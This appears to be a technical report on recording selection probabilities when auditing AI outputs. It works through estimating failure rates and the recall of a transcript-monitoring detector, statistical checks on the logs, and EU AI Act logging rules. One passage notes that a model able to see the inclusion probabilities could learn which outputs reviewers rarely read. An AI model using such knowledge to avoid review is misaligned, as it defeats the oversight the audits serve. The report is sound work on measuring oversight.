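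The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the two engines add in different orders. One engine may also change its order when it processes a different number of requests at once. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many components. A tiny rounding difference can send a token through different components, and the effect carries through the rest of the model.

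These small errors can ruin a training run. The *Diagnosing* study compared runs that used a standard generating engine with otherwise identical runs whose engine reproduced the training engine's numbers exactly. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard run's score on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the exact run reached 0.534.

The researchers then tested whether using the recorded probability instead of a recalculated one helps. With a smaller model, the exact run kept a training reward of about 0.93. The reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero when the training engine recalculated the old probabilities, but fell to about 0.4 without collapsing when it used the probabilities the generating engine had recorded.

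Recording the probability was therefore not enough to fix training. The researchers' explanation is that the training engine still improves its own version of the model, and some of those improvements don't carry over to the generating engine. In a separate test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update. A review team estimating last month's failures doesn't have this second problem, because π is the only probability it needs.

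The engine can also report the wrong number. Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the system keeps only the first two. It then draws the first with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the log has 0.5, the token's weight is 2 instead of 1.6. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the sources of mismatch and conclude that the engine has to report the distribution it actually drew from. Yao and colleagues had to modify vLLM, a widely used generating engine, because their version didn't directly return those probabilities.

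*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation for the training framework verl, calls it a common mistake to assume that the recalculated probabilities are the ones that produced the text. To use verl's correction, developers must set it to record probabilities during generation. Yu and colleagues also require the raw value from the sampling step.

A review pipeline has the same problem if π depends on a detector's score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a failed transcript originally scored 0.801, so its π was 0.2. When an analyst scores it again, the same detector returns 0.799, so the analyst assigns a π of 0.005. The failure then counts as 200 failures instead of 5. Such small differences in score matter mainly near the threshold, and they don't matter at all if every output has the same configured π.

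If a team does rescore old outputs, it can find out how much of the change comes from the software and how much from the model. Li and colleagues split the gap in a token's log-probability as follows:

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Here q is the probability from the generating engine, and p_old and p_new are the training engine's probabilities with the old and new model weights. The first bracket measures the effect of the new weights, and the second measures the difference between engines. In their experiments, the difference between engines stayed roughly constant during training, while the effect of the new weights grew. A review team could make the same comparison with detector scores. If an output scored 0.82 originally, 0.80 with the old detector on new software and 0.70 with the new detector, the software accounts for 0.02 of the drop and the new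 detector for 0.10.

### Comparing counts with probabilities

In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that checking the logged probabilities was one of the most critical steps in their work. They randomized which spelling corrections a commercial search engine used and collected about 15 million result pages in a week. Besides replaying draws from saved seeds, they proposed two statistical tests.

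The *arithmetic mean test* compares how often the system chose a particular action, a*, with how often it should have:

number of rows with action a* ≈ Σ p(a*)

The sum includes every row, even those where the system chose something else. In the audit example, 990,000 unflagged transcripts with a π of 0.005 should give 4,950 reviews. Reviewers skip 250 long transcripts, so only 4,700 have labels. If the sampler decides about each transcript independently, the standard deviation of the count is √(990,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 70. The shortfall is more than three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

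Li and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to judge whether a gap is too large. It holds for any set of probabilities, but its bound is far too loose when they are small. At the 95% level, it would allow a gap of about 1,350 reviews here, so the test would miss the problem.

The arithmetic mean test can also miss errors that cancel. Suppose the log gives one group of 1,000 outputs a π of 0.1 and another group of 1,000 a π of 0.5. If someone has swapped the two values, the system will review about 500 outputs from the first group and 100 from the second. The total is about 600 either way, so the test passes.

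The *harmonic mean test* can detect the swap. For any action whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1,

average of [1/p(a*) if the system chose a*, otherwise 1/(1 − p(a*))] ≈ 2

In the example, the 500 reviewed outputs in the first group count 10 times each, and the 500 unreviewed ones count 1.11 times each. In the second group, all 1,000 outputs count twice. The average is (5,000 + 556 + 2,000)/2,000, or about 3.8, so the test fails, as it should.

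This test can't detect a wrong π if the log gives every output a π of 0.5. Each output then counts twice whether or not anyone reviewed it, so the average is 2 whatever the true π. The arithmetic mean test would show that the number of reviews doesn't match the logged π.

The tests exposed faults in earlier rounds of data collection. Li and colleagues fixed these and found no major problems in their final dataset, but they caution that the tests detect only some errors.

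### Checking that the weights average one

The two tests above need the probability of a* even in rows where the system chose something else. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, propose a check that needs only the propensity of the action in each row. For any target policy h,

(1/n) × Σ h(a | x) / p ≈ 1

where h(a | x) is the probability that the target policy would choose the logged action. Each term is an *importance weight*, the same weight that an analyst would apply to the reward.

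One version of the check uses a target policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The invented news site's log has 1,800 rows with a propensity of 0.9 and 200 with a propensity of 0.1, so the average weight is (1,800 × 0.5/0.9 + 200 × 0.5/0.1)/2,000 = 1. If the site always showed each reader the preferred article, every propensity would be 1 and the average weight would be 0.5. London and Joachims prove that, in this version, missing support always lowers the expected average below 1.

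Wrong probabilities can still pass the test. In one example, the log records probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for three actions, but the true values are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The ratios of true to logged probability are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average to 1.

Their other version checks each action separately, with a target policy that always picks that action. In the example it gives 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the errors are obvious. London and Joachims designed it for systems that filter choices after the draw, such as a music service that removes explicit songs from recommendations to children. The average falls below 1 for the filtered songs and rises above 1 for the others. Because this version runs a test for every action, it raises more false alarms. In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 rows, both versions almost always detected the problem when the rarest action was unavailable in at least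 a tenth of the rows.

If the target policy is "review everything", the weights of the reviewed outputs should add up to N, the number of outputs. In the million-transcript example they do, since 2,000 × 5 + 4,950 × 200 = 1,000,000. If reviewers skip 250 long transcripts, the weights add up to only 950,000, an average of 0.95 per output. Those skips lowered the failure estimate for unflagged transcripts by 20%, so a small gap in the weights can mean a much larger error in the result.

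Now suppose that reviewers replace the 250 skipped transcripts with shorter ones. The number of reviews is again 4,950 and the overall average is 1, so neither check reveals the problem. But the sampler drew 500 long transcripts at a rate of 0.5%, which implies about 100,000 long transcripts. The 250 that reviewers read have a total weight of 50,000, so the average for long transcripts is 0.5. The average for shorter ones is 1.06. A team should therefore run the check separately by length, topic and anything else that might lead a reviewer to skip an output.

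The check is now common enough that the documentation of swift, a framework for training language models, lists the average importance weight among its diagnostics, with an ideal value of 1.0. The average tests whether the recorded probabilities match the actual draws. It doesn't measure how closely the generating and training engines agree, so developers have to look at the spread of the weights for that. For example, if the generating engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the training engine gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, which still average 1.

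### How researchers validated the Criteo dataset

The advertising company Criteo fills banner ads with products a user may want to buy. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released a log of more than 103 million of these banners. They describe it as the first public dataset of its kind with accurately logged propensities. Criteo kept the same logging policy and feature encoding throughout the collection period.

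Each banner shows between one and six products. The system gives every candidate a score and draws products one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the scores of those that remain. If three candidates score 5, 3 and 2, the first has a 5/10 chance of taking the first slot. If it does, the second has a 3/5 chance of taking the next one. A banner showing just those two products in that order therefore has a propensity of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

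Lefortier and colleagues couldn't use the arithmetic and harmonic mean tests, because these need a fixed set of actions and each banner had different candidates. They checked the average weight instead. Criteo had kept only 10% of the banners that got no clicks, so the researchers first had to count each of those rows ten times. The 21 million rows for one-product banners represent about 203 million banners.

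They tried several target policies, from the logging policy itself to one that picks products uniformly at random. The logging policy gives an average of exactly 1 by construction. These are the results for the uniform policy:

| Products in banner | Largest value of 1/propensity | Average weight, with 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540,000 | 0.982 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 340 million | 0.931 ± 0.048 |
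| 3 | 32 billion | 0.860 ± 0.090 |
| 4 | 9.8 trillion | 0.877 ± 0.389 |
| 5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.373 ± 0.115 |
| 6 | 2,300 trillion | 0.506 ± 0.066 |

The averages for large banners are far below 1, but the propensities could still be correct. Some banners have such tiny propensities that they are unlikely to appear even once in millions of rows. In theory their enormous weights would bring the average up to 1, so a log without them has a lower average. The interval around that average is also too narrow, because it is calculated without the largest weights.

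Lefortier and colleagues therefore used only one-product banners to compare learning methods. Even for these banners, the interval of 0.970 to 0.994 excludes 1, though by a small margin. The result supports using the dataset for policies fairly close to the logging policy more than for very different ones. A review team can avoid most of this difficulty by setting a reasonably high minimum for π. With a minimum of 0.005, no output gets a weight above 200.

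### Which errors each test catches

The table applies the tests to a review pipeline. "Replay" means repeating each draw from its seed and comparing the result with the outputs that reviewers labeled.

| Error | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Average weight, overall | Average weight, by group | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers skip outputs, or a queue drops them | Yes | Yes, unless π is 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
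| Reviewers replace skipped outputs with others that have the same π | No | No | No | Yes, if the groups differ in what reviewers skip | Yes |
| Two equal groups have their values of π swapped | No | Usually | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Some outputs have a π of zero, correctly logged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A label is wrong, or a feature changed after the draw | No | No | No | No | Only if the feature affects π |

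A "yes" holds only if there is enough data to tell the error from chance. A team should choose its target policies and groups before it looks at the results, because London and Joachims show that a target policy fitted to the log can cause a false alarm or hide a real fault. Jeunen and London (2023) prove in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* that the statistical tests can pass even when the probabilities are estimates from incomplete data.

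A more direct check is to compare an estimate with a result that doesn't depend on the logged probabilities. Li and colleagues ran a second policy on the search engine during the same week and found that their estimates closely matched its actual results. An estimate that ignored the logged probabilities was much further off. A review team could read every output in a small random sample of its traffic and compare the failure rate with the weighted estimate. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a sample of 5,000 outputs would contain about 20 failures, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the comparison would detect only large errors. Pinterest's comparison of estimates under old and new risk scores takes less work because it reuses existing labels, but it can't detect errors that affect both estimates equally.

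## The full record and the cost of each missing field

A full record of one reviewed output has 17 fields. The example values below describe one transcript from the million-transcript example. The detector flagged it, the sampler drew it, and a reviewer judged it a failure.

| Field | Example value | What it makes possible | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The output and its population* | | | |
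| Output ID | t-0482193 | Joining the draw, the transcript and the label | One transcript can count twice if two routes pick it |
| Conversation ID | c-77310 | A standard error that allows for outputs that fail together | The estimate looks more precise than it is |
| Population | All agent transcripts from March, 1,000,000 in total | A known number for the weights to add up to | Nobody can tell which outputs the rate covers |
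| Values the sampler used | Coding task, long | Recalculating π and checking it by group | Skipping within a group goes unnoticed |
| *The detector* | | | |
| Detector version | Monitor 4.2, prompt 17 | Knowing which scores are comparable | A new detector can look like a change in the outputs |
| Score | 0.93 | Testing thresholds the team never used | Analysts can evaluate only the threshold in force |
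| Flag threshold | 0.8 or above | Separating periods in which "flagged" meant different things | Analysts pool flags that don't belong together |
| *The selection* | | | |
| Probability on each route | Flag sample 0.2, audit 0 | Combining routes correctly | Outputs with two routes get the wrong weight |
| Inclusion probability, π | 0.2 | Weighted totals and rates | Uneven selection distorts every total |
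| Method, with the seed or the draw | Simple random sample, seed 90417 | Repeating the draw | Random selection and hand-picking look the same |
| Batch constants | 2,000 drawn from 10,000 | Recalculating π and the joint probabilities | The standard error rests on guesses about the design |
| *What happened next* | | | |
| Selected | Yes | Comparing the number of draws with the sum of π | Nobody can check whether π is right |
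| Reviewed | Yes (or skipped, deleted, no label yet) | Correcting for outputs that reviewers skipped | Skipped outputs silently count as if nobody had drawn them |
| *The review* | | | |
| Reviewer | R-12 | Measuring each reviewer's errors | Errors by one reviewer look like failures by the model |
| Label | Failure | Any estimate at all | Everything |
| Version of the labeling standard | 3.1 | Comparing labels from different months | A stricter standard looks like a worse model |
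| Times | Output 3 March, draw 1 April, label 4 April | Matching each output to the rules then in force | Late labels and changed rules are hard to spot |

The list combines practices from several companies, and none of the systems described so far logs every field on it. For example, Manapat lists the score, the probability and both decisions among the things Stripe saves for each payment, but does not mention a model version.

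### What to keep for outputs that nobody reviewed

The reviewer, the label, the version of the labeling standard and the time of the label exist only for reviewed outputs. The other fields apply to every output, including those the sampler did not select. An analyst needs those fields to count how many outputs would score above a different threshold, to compare the number of reviews with the sum of π, and to find outputs that had no chance of review.

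Many of these values are the same for a whole batch. The log can store the detector version, threshold, sampling method, seed and batch constants once under a batch number, and each row can then include that number instead of repeating them.

If a company can't keep a row for every unselected output, it can keep totals instead. For each group of outputs with the same π, it needs the number of outputs, the number selected and the number reviewed. The example would need one line of counts for the 10,000 flagged transcripts and one for the 990,000 unflagged ones. Splitting the counts by score lets analysts test other thresholds, and splitting by length and task type lets them check π by group. With 20 score ranges, three lengths and two task types, 120 sets of counts replace 993,050 rows.

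If π differs from one output to the next, the team should also save three sums:

- Σ π over all outputs, which is the expected number of selections
- Σ π(1 − π) over all outputs, which is the variance of that number if the draws are independent
- Σ 1/(1 − π) over the unselected outputs, which the harmonic mean test needs

The total number of outputs should come from the system that served them. If an analyst calculates it by adding up the weights of the reviewed outputs, the check on the weights compares that sum with itself, so it always passes, even when reviews were skipped.

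Teams store only the totals they expect to need, but they can estimate some of the others from a sample. When Pinterest has no stored total of views for a segment, such as a country, Dobi and colleagues estimate that total from the sample too. A review team can do the same. If 99 of the 4,950 audited unflagged transcripts are in Portuguese, they represent about 19,800 transcripts. This works only if the team recorded the language of the reviewed transcripts or can still look it up.

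A team can run a new detector on the unselected outputs, or send more of them to reviewers, only if it has kept the outputs themselves and not just totals.

### Removing one field at a time

With every field in place, the million-transcript log gives estimates of 4,000 failures, a 0.4% failure rate and 50% recall. The table shows what happens to these estimates when one field is missing.

| Missing | Estimate without it | Estimate with it |
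|---|---|---|
| π | Failure rate 5.9%, recall 98% | Failure rate 0.4%, recall 50% |
| Reviewed sample of unflagged transcripts | 2,000 flagged failures, recall unknown | 4,000 failures, recall 50% |
| Whether the selection was random | 2,000 flagged failures | 800, if reviewers read the highest scores and 5% of the rest fail |
| Threshold, after a change | 6,625 flagged failures in two months | 4,600 |
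| Whether reviewers read what the sampler drew | 1,600 unflagged failures | 2,000 |
| Reviewers' error rates | 4,000 failures, recall 50% | About 3,340 failures, recall 66% |

**Inclusion probability.** Without π or the group totals, an analyst has only raw counts, which give an unweighted failure rate of 5.9%. The detector had flagged 400 of the 410 failures that reviewers found, so it seems to catch 98% of failures. The error in recall may be more dangerous than the error in the failure rate, because it makes a detector that misses half of all failures look nearly perfect.

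**Reviewed unflagged outputs.** If reviewers had read only flagged transcripts, they could still use the log to estimate 2,000 flagged failures and a precision of 20%. But recall could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%, because the unflagged transcripts might contain anywhere from zero to 990,000 failures.

**Randomization.** Suppose the log records that reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts and found 400 failures, but not how they chose which transcripts to read. If they chose at random, the flagged group contains an estimated 2,000 failures. If they read the 2,000 with the highest scores and 5% of the other 8,000 are failures, the flagged group contains 400 + 400 = 800. With another 2,000 failures among the unflagged transcripts, recall is 50% in the first case and 800/2,800, or 29%, in the second.

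Saved scores can rule out this explanation. In the example, 4,000 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts scored at least 0.9. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 800 of them, whereas the 2,000 highest-scoring transcripts would all score at least 0.9. But an analyst can't tell from the scores whether reviewers preferred short transcripts or familiar topics. The analyst can check for any preference that the log has a field for, but needs a record of the draw to rule out the others.

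**Threshold.** Suppose the team lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 at the start of the next month, and the number of flags rises from 10,000 to 40,000. Reviewers still have time for only 2,000, so π for a flagged transcript falls to 0.05. They find 130 failures. The correct total for the two months is

400/0.2 + 130/0.05 = 2,000 + 2,600 = 4,600 flagged failures

An analyst who doesn't know about the change and has to work out π from counts has no reason to separate the months. Reviewers read 4,000 of 50,000 flagged transcripts, a rate of 0.08, so the analyst would estimate 530/0.08 = 6,625 failures, which is 44% too high. With the pooled rate, each failure counts 12.5 times, but first-month failures should count 5 times and second-month failures 20 times.

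If every row had its own π, the total would be right even without the threshold, but the analyst could still misread the trend. The share of reviewed flags that are failures falls from 20% to 6.5%, which looks as if the model improved a lot. If the log included the threshold, the analyst could see that the detector probably now flags less suspicious transcripts too. If the second month's transcripts resembled the first month's, the 30,000 extra flags added 600 failures, a rate of 2%.

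**Completed reviews.** The totals of 1,600 and 2,000 differ because, in the earlier case, reviewers skipped half of the long transcripts in the audit. A log that lists only completed reviews does not record the 250 missing reviews.

**Reviewer and labeling standard.** Labels contain errors, and a team can correct for them if it knows how often they occur. Dobi and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

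true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where f is the share of good outputs that reviewers wrongly label as failures and r is the share of failures that they recognize. Suppose f is 0.1% and r is 90%, for flagged and unflagged transcripts alike. The measured rate of 0.4% becomes 0.003/0.899, or 0.334%, which is about 3,340 failures. Most of the correction falls on the unflagged group, where the estimate drops from 2,000 to about 1,120. The flagged estimate rises to about 2,210, so recall is 66%. One wrong label in a thousand good transcripts was enough to make a detector that catches two-thirds of failures look as if it caught half.

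To estimate f and r, the team has to check a sample of labels and know who made each one and under which standard. Dobi and colleagues warn that a convenient set of test items can give the wrong error rates, because labelers may make more mistakes on risky content. Pinterest therefore draws its validation items from the same probability sample. It corrects its published rate only once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the transcript example, f is a quarter of the measured rate, so a team following that rule would apply the correction.

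The stored rows also show which labels are most useful to recheck. When an estimate moves unexpectedly, Pinterest relabels the same sampled items and sends the positives that most influence the result to experts. In the transcript example, the ten unflagged failures make up half of the estimated total, so an expert can check the labels behind half of the estimate by rereading those ten transcripts.

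### Which losses a team can repair later

The table lists missing fields by how hard they are to recover, from those that are permanently lost to those that are easy to reconstruct months later.

| Missing | What could replace it | When that stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw that nobody made | A new random sample of the stored outputs | When the company deletes the outputs |
| The method of selection | Sampling code, or written instructions to reviewers | At once, if neither exists |
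| π and the route probabilities | A recalculation from the old rule and its inputs | When anyone overwrites the rule or an input |
| Which selected outputs reviewers skipped | A repeat of the draw, compared with the labels | When the seed or the list of outputs is gone |
| Score | A new run of the old detector | When the detector or the outputs are gone |
| Label, or version of the labeling standard | A new review | When the company deletes the outputs |
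| Threshold | The gap between the highest unflagged and lowest flagged score | When the scores are gone |
| Number of outputs | Server or billing records | When those records expire |

The most serious gap is the lack of a random draw, because later record-keeping cannot make a past selection random. A team can still estimate last month's failures from a new sample, but it has to pay for the reviews again. The next most serious gap is a missing record of the selection method, because the team may have no other evidence of how it chose the items.

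π ranks higher than the score even though it often follows from a simple rule. To recalculate it, an analyst needs the rule, its settings, the order in which it ran and the values it used, all as they were on the day. For a fixed 0.5% audit this is easy. For a rule that depends on detector scores, a user's history and the length of the queue, losing any one of these can make π impossible to recover.

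The threshold is near the bottom because the other fields nearly determine it. If the log has a score and a flag for every output, the threshold lies between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score, for example between 0.7998 and 0.8001. But the analyst has to estimate the threshold separately for each period and detector version, so an undated change can still cause trouble.

Three of the repairs in the table require the outputs themselves: drawing a new random sample, rerunning the old detector and repeating the review. A company that plans to delete its transcripts should therefore finish the audit first and save the scores and selection probabilities, which take up very little space.

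### Storage, privacy and retention

Recording the selection probability π for every output takes far less storage than keeping every output. If a row of IDs, scores and probabilities takes 80 bytes and the average agent transcript takes 40 kilobytes, a million rows take 80 megabytes, while a million transcripts take 40 gigabytes, or 500 times as much.

Labels probably cost more than either. For each item, Pinterest's labeling model processes about 3,000 tokens of policy instructions and 400 tokens per image, and generates up to 100 tokens. It labels 100,000 items a day in one policy area. Saving the probabilities adds almost nothing to the cost of labeling.

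The sampler can still slow a live service if it has to run before each response. On MSN, Microsoft's Decision Service increased processor use per request by 4.9%, which the MSN team accepted. That figure covers the whole service, including the model that chose the articles. A pipeline that only reviews finished outputs can run the sampler later, when nobody is waiting for a response.

Long descriptions of context take up more space than probabilities. MSN's logs contained about 1,000 features for each possible article. Agarwal and colleagues saved space by sending repeated information, such as an article's features, in full only occasionally and sending a short reference to it the rest of the time. Events could arrive out of order, so the learning software sometimes had to hold an event until the information it referred to arrived. The queue of held events was usually empty but occasionally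 reached 2,250.

A review log can also store references to detector prompts and labeling standards, as long as nobody can edit the entries they point to. If someone corrects "prompt 17" in place, every old row that refers to it becomes wrong.

Most of the private information is in the transcripts, but the selection fields can also reveal some. A conversation ID can lead back to a user, and if the sampler uses a user's earlier flags, the log contains part of that user's history. Leaving those values out would make π impossible to check. It is better for the sampler itself to use broad categories, such as no earlier flags, one to five, or more than five. The log can then record exactly what the sampler used without including the precise count.

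The probabilities also need protection, because someone who can see π before sending a request can learn which kinds of output reviewers rarely read. Analysts need access to these fields, but the users and models under review should not have it. The log can identify reviewers by code, with the list of names stored elsewhere.

Pinterest's system also keeps measurement separate from users' identities. The labeling model receives the content and its metadata but no information about who the users are, and Pinterest never uses the labels to take action against a user. It keeps the samples and labels in tables with restricted access and limited retention.

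Retention limits can also change π. Suppose users delete 2% of the million transcripts before the audit begins. Those 20,000 transcripts had no chance of review, and the deletions may not be random, since users might be more likely to delete conversations that went badly. If the estimate of 4,000 failures was based only on the remaining 980,000 transcripts, it covers only those. The log should include a count of deleted transcripts so that readers know how many the estimate leaves out.

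A similar problem arises if the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, draws its sample at the end of the month and gives reviewers ten days to read it. By the tenth day, the transcripts from the start of the month are gone, and any that reviewers hadn't reached will never get a label. The company can avoid this by copying the selected transcripts to a separate store that keeps them longer. If the law or a user's request requires it to delete one of these copies too, it should mark the row "deleted" rather than remove it.

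Labels can take a long time to arrive. Manapat's example leaves a gap of about 60 days between the last payment used for training or validation and the day of training, because cardholders may take weeks or months to notice and dispute a fraud. A failure in AI-written code might take just as long to surface. The team has to keep the selection row at least until the label arrives, and longer if it wants to compare this year's failure rate with last year's.

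### What the EU AI Act and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and help *deployers*, the organizations that use the system, monitor its operation.

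The duty doesn't apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for the high-risk systems covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

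Article 12 doesn't ask for an inclusion probability, a record of the draw or a flag threshold. The guide to record-keeping by the aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what concrete data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. For these systems, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists four minimum requirements:

- the start and end of each use
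- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the results

Two of these, the time and the reviewer, correspond to fields in the full record. The requirement to keep input data covers only searches that produced a match, which is like reviewing only flagged outputs. With that minimum alone, an auditor could check for false matches but couldn't estimate how many people the system had failed to recognize.

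Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text). Deployers also have a six-month minimum, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. Six months is long enough for most late labels to arrive, but too short for comparing one year with the next.

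Standards could fill in the details. A company that follows a *harmonized* standard, one the EU has formally listed for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as its start date as a harmonized standard. The standard covers quality management rather than the content of logs.

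Two standards on logging are in preparation. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standard builds on the technical work in the international one and connects it to the Act. Catalog entries for the drafts give publication dates in mid-2027.

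An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a typical log entry as having a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a measure of severity. VDE's summary of what logs must contain adds error messages, failed operations, recovery attempts, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs, but doesn't mention selection probabilities.

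The draft also tells companies to choose which events to log based on risk. This is sensible for investigating accidents, but a log of only the events a company considers risky has the same gap as a pipeline that reviews only flagged outputs. The gap in the log is harder to repair because the company may not have kept the other events.

The draft also suggests allowing a company to log inputs more frequently during a cyberattack, which shows why the log should include the sampling rate. Suppose a company normally logs a random 1% of inputs and raises this to 20% during an attack. If it logs 50 suspicious inputs on an ordinary day and 1,000 on the day of the attack, both counts represent about 5,000 suspicious inputs, but anyone who reads the entries without the rates will see a twentyfold increase.

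The closest the draft comes to a sampling rate is requiring the system's technical documentation to explain the criteria for logging events and recommend how often to log them. The documentation must also cover retention and what happens when the log runs out of memory. An analyst could use the documentation to reconstruct the intended rate, but the rate in force on a particular day may differ.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to use a system's automatic logs to reconstruct how it was working. An authority or provider should be able to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logging the detector version would help with this if the detector is part of the system. Logging π wouldn't help, because an investigator reconstructing one event doesn't need to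 know how many other events it represents.

Other parts of the European draft come closer to requiring an estimate. Its examples of events to log include changes in the accuracy of a system's predictions. To notice such a change, a provider has to compare predictions with correct answers. If people check only some predictions, and some are more likely to be checked than others, the provider needs π to estimate the accuracy. Another section covers continually reassessing which events to log. Each reassessment could change what the log covers, so the date and version of the logging rules matter as much as those of the detector.

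For irreversible harms, the European draft ties retention to the time needed to identify and attribute the harm, which could mean keeping logs well beyond six months. Neither draft prevents a company from adding selection fields. VDE notes that the international draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so a company could put π, the sampling method and the threshold in the data portion of each entry.

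## Whether a missing probability can be recovered afterwards

A team that didn't log π may still be able to recover it. If the sampler's code, version, settings and inputs survive, the team can rerun the sampler, which is called *replay*. If the sampler is gone but the log holds everything that influenced selection, the team can estimate π from how often each kind of output reached reviewers. If the team never saved something that influenced selection, no calculation on the log will reliably give the right π, and a wrong estimate may still look sound.

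Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that technology firms don't routinely log selection probabilities for everything they show. Calculating them takes a lot of computation when the catalog is large, and many algorithms draw an item without calculating its probability.

### Replay

If a formula produced π, an analyst with the old settings and inputs can recompute it. If the sampler only makes draws, the analyst has to estimate π by running the sampler many times and counting how often it selects the item.

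*Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* recovered selection probabilities for data from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company. An algorithm chose among about 55 ad designs by *Thompson sampling*. For each design, it drew a plausible click rate at random, based on the clicks so far, and showed the design with the highest draw. The researchers simulated these draws many times to estimate each design's probability. The algorithm updated its parameters only every six hours, so the seven-day test required just 28 sets of probabilities.

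Athey and colleagues suggest a similar method for chatbots. An analyst resends the saved query and context to the same model version several times and counts how many responses have the feature of interest, such as a friendly tone. The analyst doesn't need to know which parts of the context mattered, because the model receives all of it. Providers have kept many, but not all, old versions available for a while.

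A review team could use this method if a language model decides which transcripts go to reviewers. If the model selects a saved transcript in 30 of 100 repeat runs, that transcript's π is about 0.3. Estimating small probabilities takes far more runs, because the typical relative error after R runs is √[(1 − π)/(πR)]. For a π of 0.005, the error is about 45% after 1,000 runs, and reducing it to 10% takes about 20,000.

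### Estimation

Suppose the million-transcript log has lost π but still shows which transcripts the detector flagged and which reviewers read. The shares that reviewers read in the flagged and unflagged groups are 0.2 and 0.005, which match the lost probabilities exactly. If selection depended on several features, the analyst can fit a model that predicts from those features whether an output was reviewed.

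Estimating a missing selection probability from recorded features works only if, among outputs with the same features, selection was unrelated to whether the output failed. Statisticians call this *unconfoundedness*. The log can omit an influence on selection that is unrelated to failure, such as the last digit of a transcript's ID. Every kind of output must also have had some chance of review, and the model used for the estimate must be flexible enough to describe the real selection rule.

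When these conditions hold, estimation can work well. The CyberAgent study used 40 million ad impressions from one algorithm to predict the click rates of another, then compared the predictions with the actual rates. Ordinary inverse weighting had a typical relative error of 0.73, both with the simulated probabilities and with probabilities estimated from each design's share of impressions. The paper's own method had an error of 0.56 with the simulated probabilities and 0.57 with the estimated ones. It predicts clicks with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, which makes it less sensitive to small mistakes in the probabilities.

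CyberAgent's data was unusually well suited to estimating selection probabilities. The algorithm that produced the log ignored user characteristics and kept its parameters fixed for six hours at a time, so a design's share of impressions in each period could serve as an estimate of its selection probability. The choices of reviewers who pick transcripts by hand are much harder to model.

### Why an estimated probability can be better than the true one

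Estimated probabilities can even give more precise results than the true ones. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, show this with an example that closely resembles a review log. Everyone in the data has a recorded feature X with two possible values, but the outcome Y is available only for a random half. The variance of the estimated average, multiplied by the number of people, is

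- with the true probability of 1/2: 2 × E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X]) + E[E(Y|X)²]
- with the observed share in each group: 2 × E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The last term in the first line disappears. Suppose half of a team's outputs are coding sessions that fail 30% of the time and half are chats that fail 10% of the time. The two values are then 0.36 and 0.31, so estimating the probability reduces the variance by 14%.

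The observed share is the realized fraction described earlier, which corrects for a draw that happens to pick too many or too few outputs. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) explains that this helps because an action's total reward and its estimated probability both rise when the action happens to appear too often. Dividing the reward by the probability then cancels much of the error.

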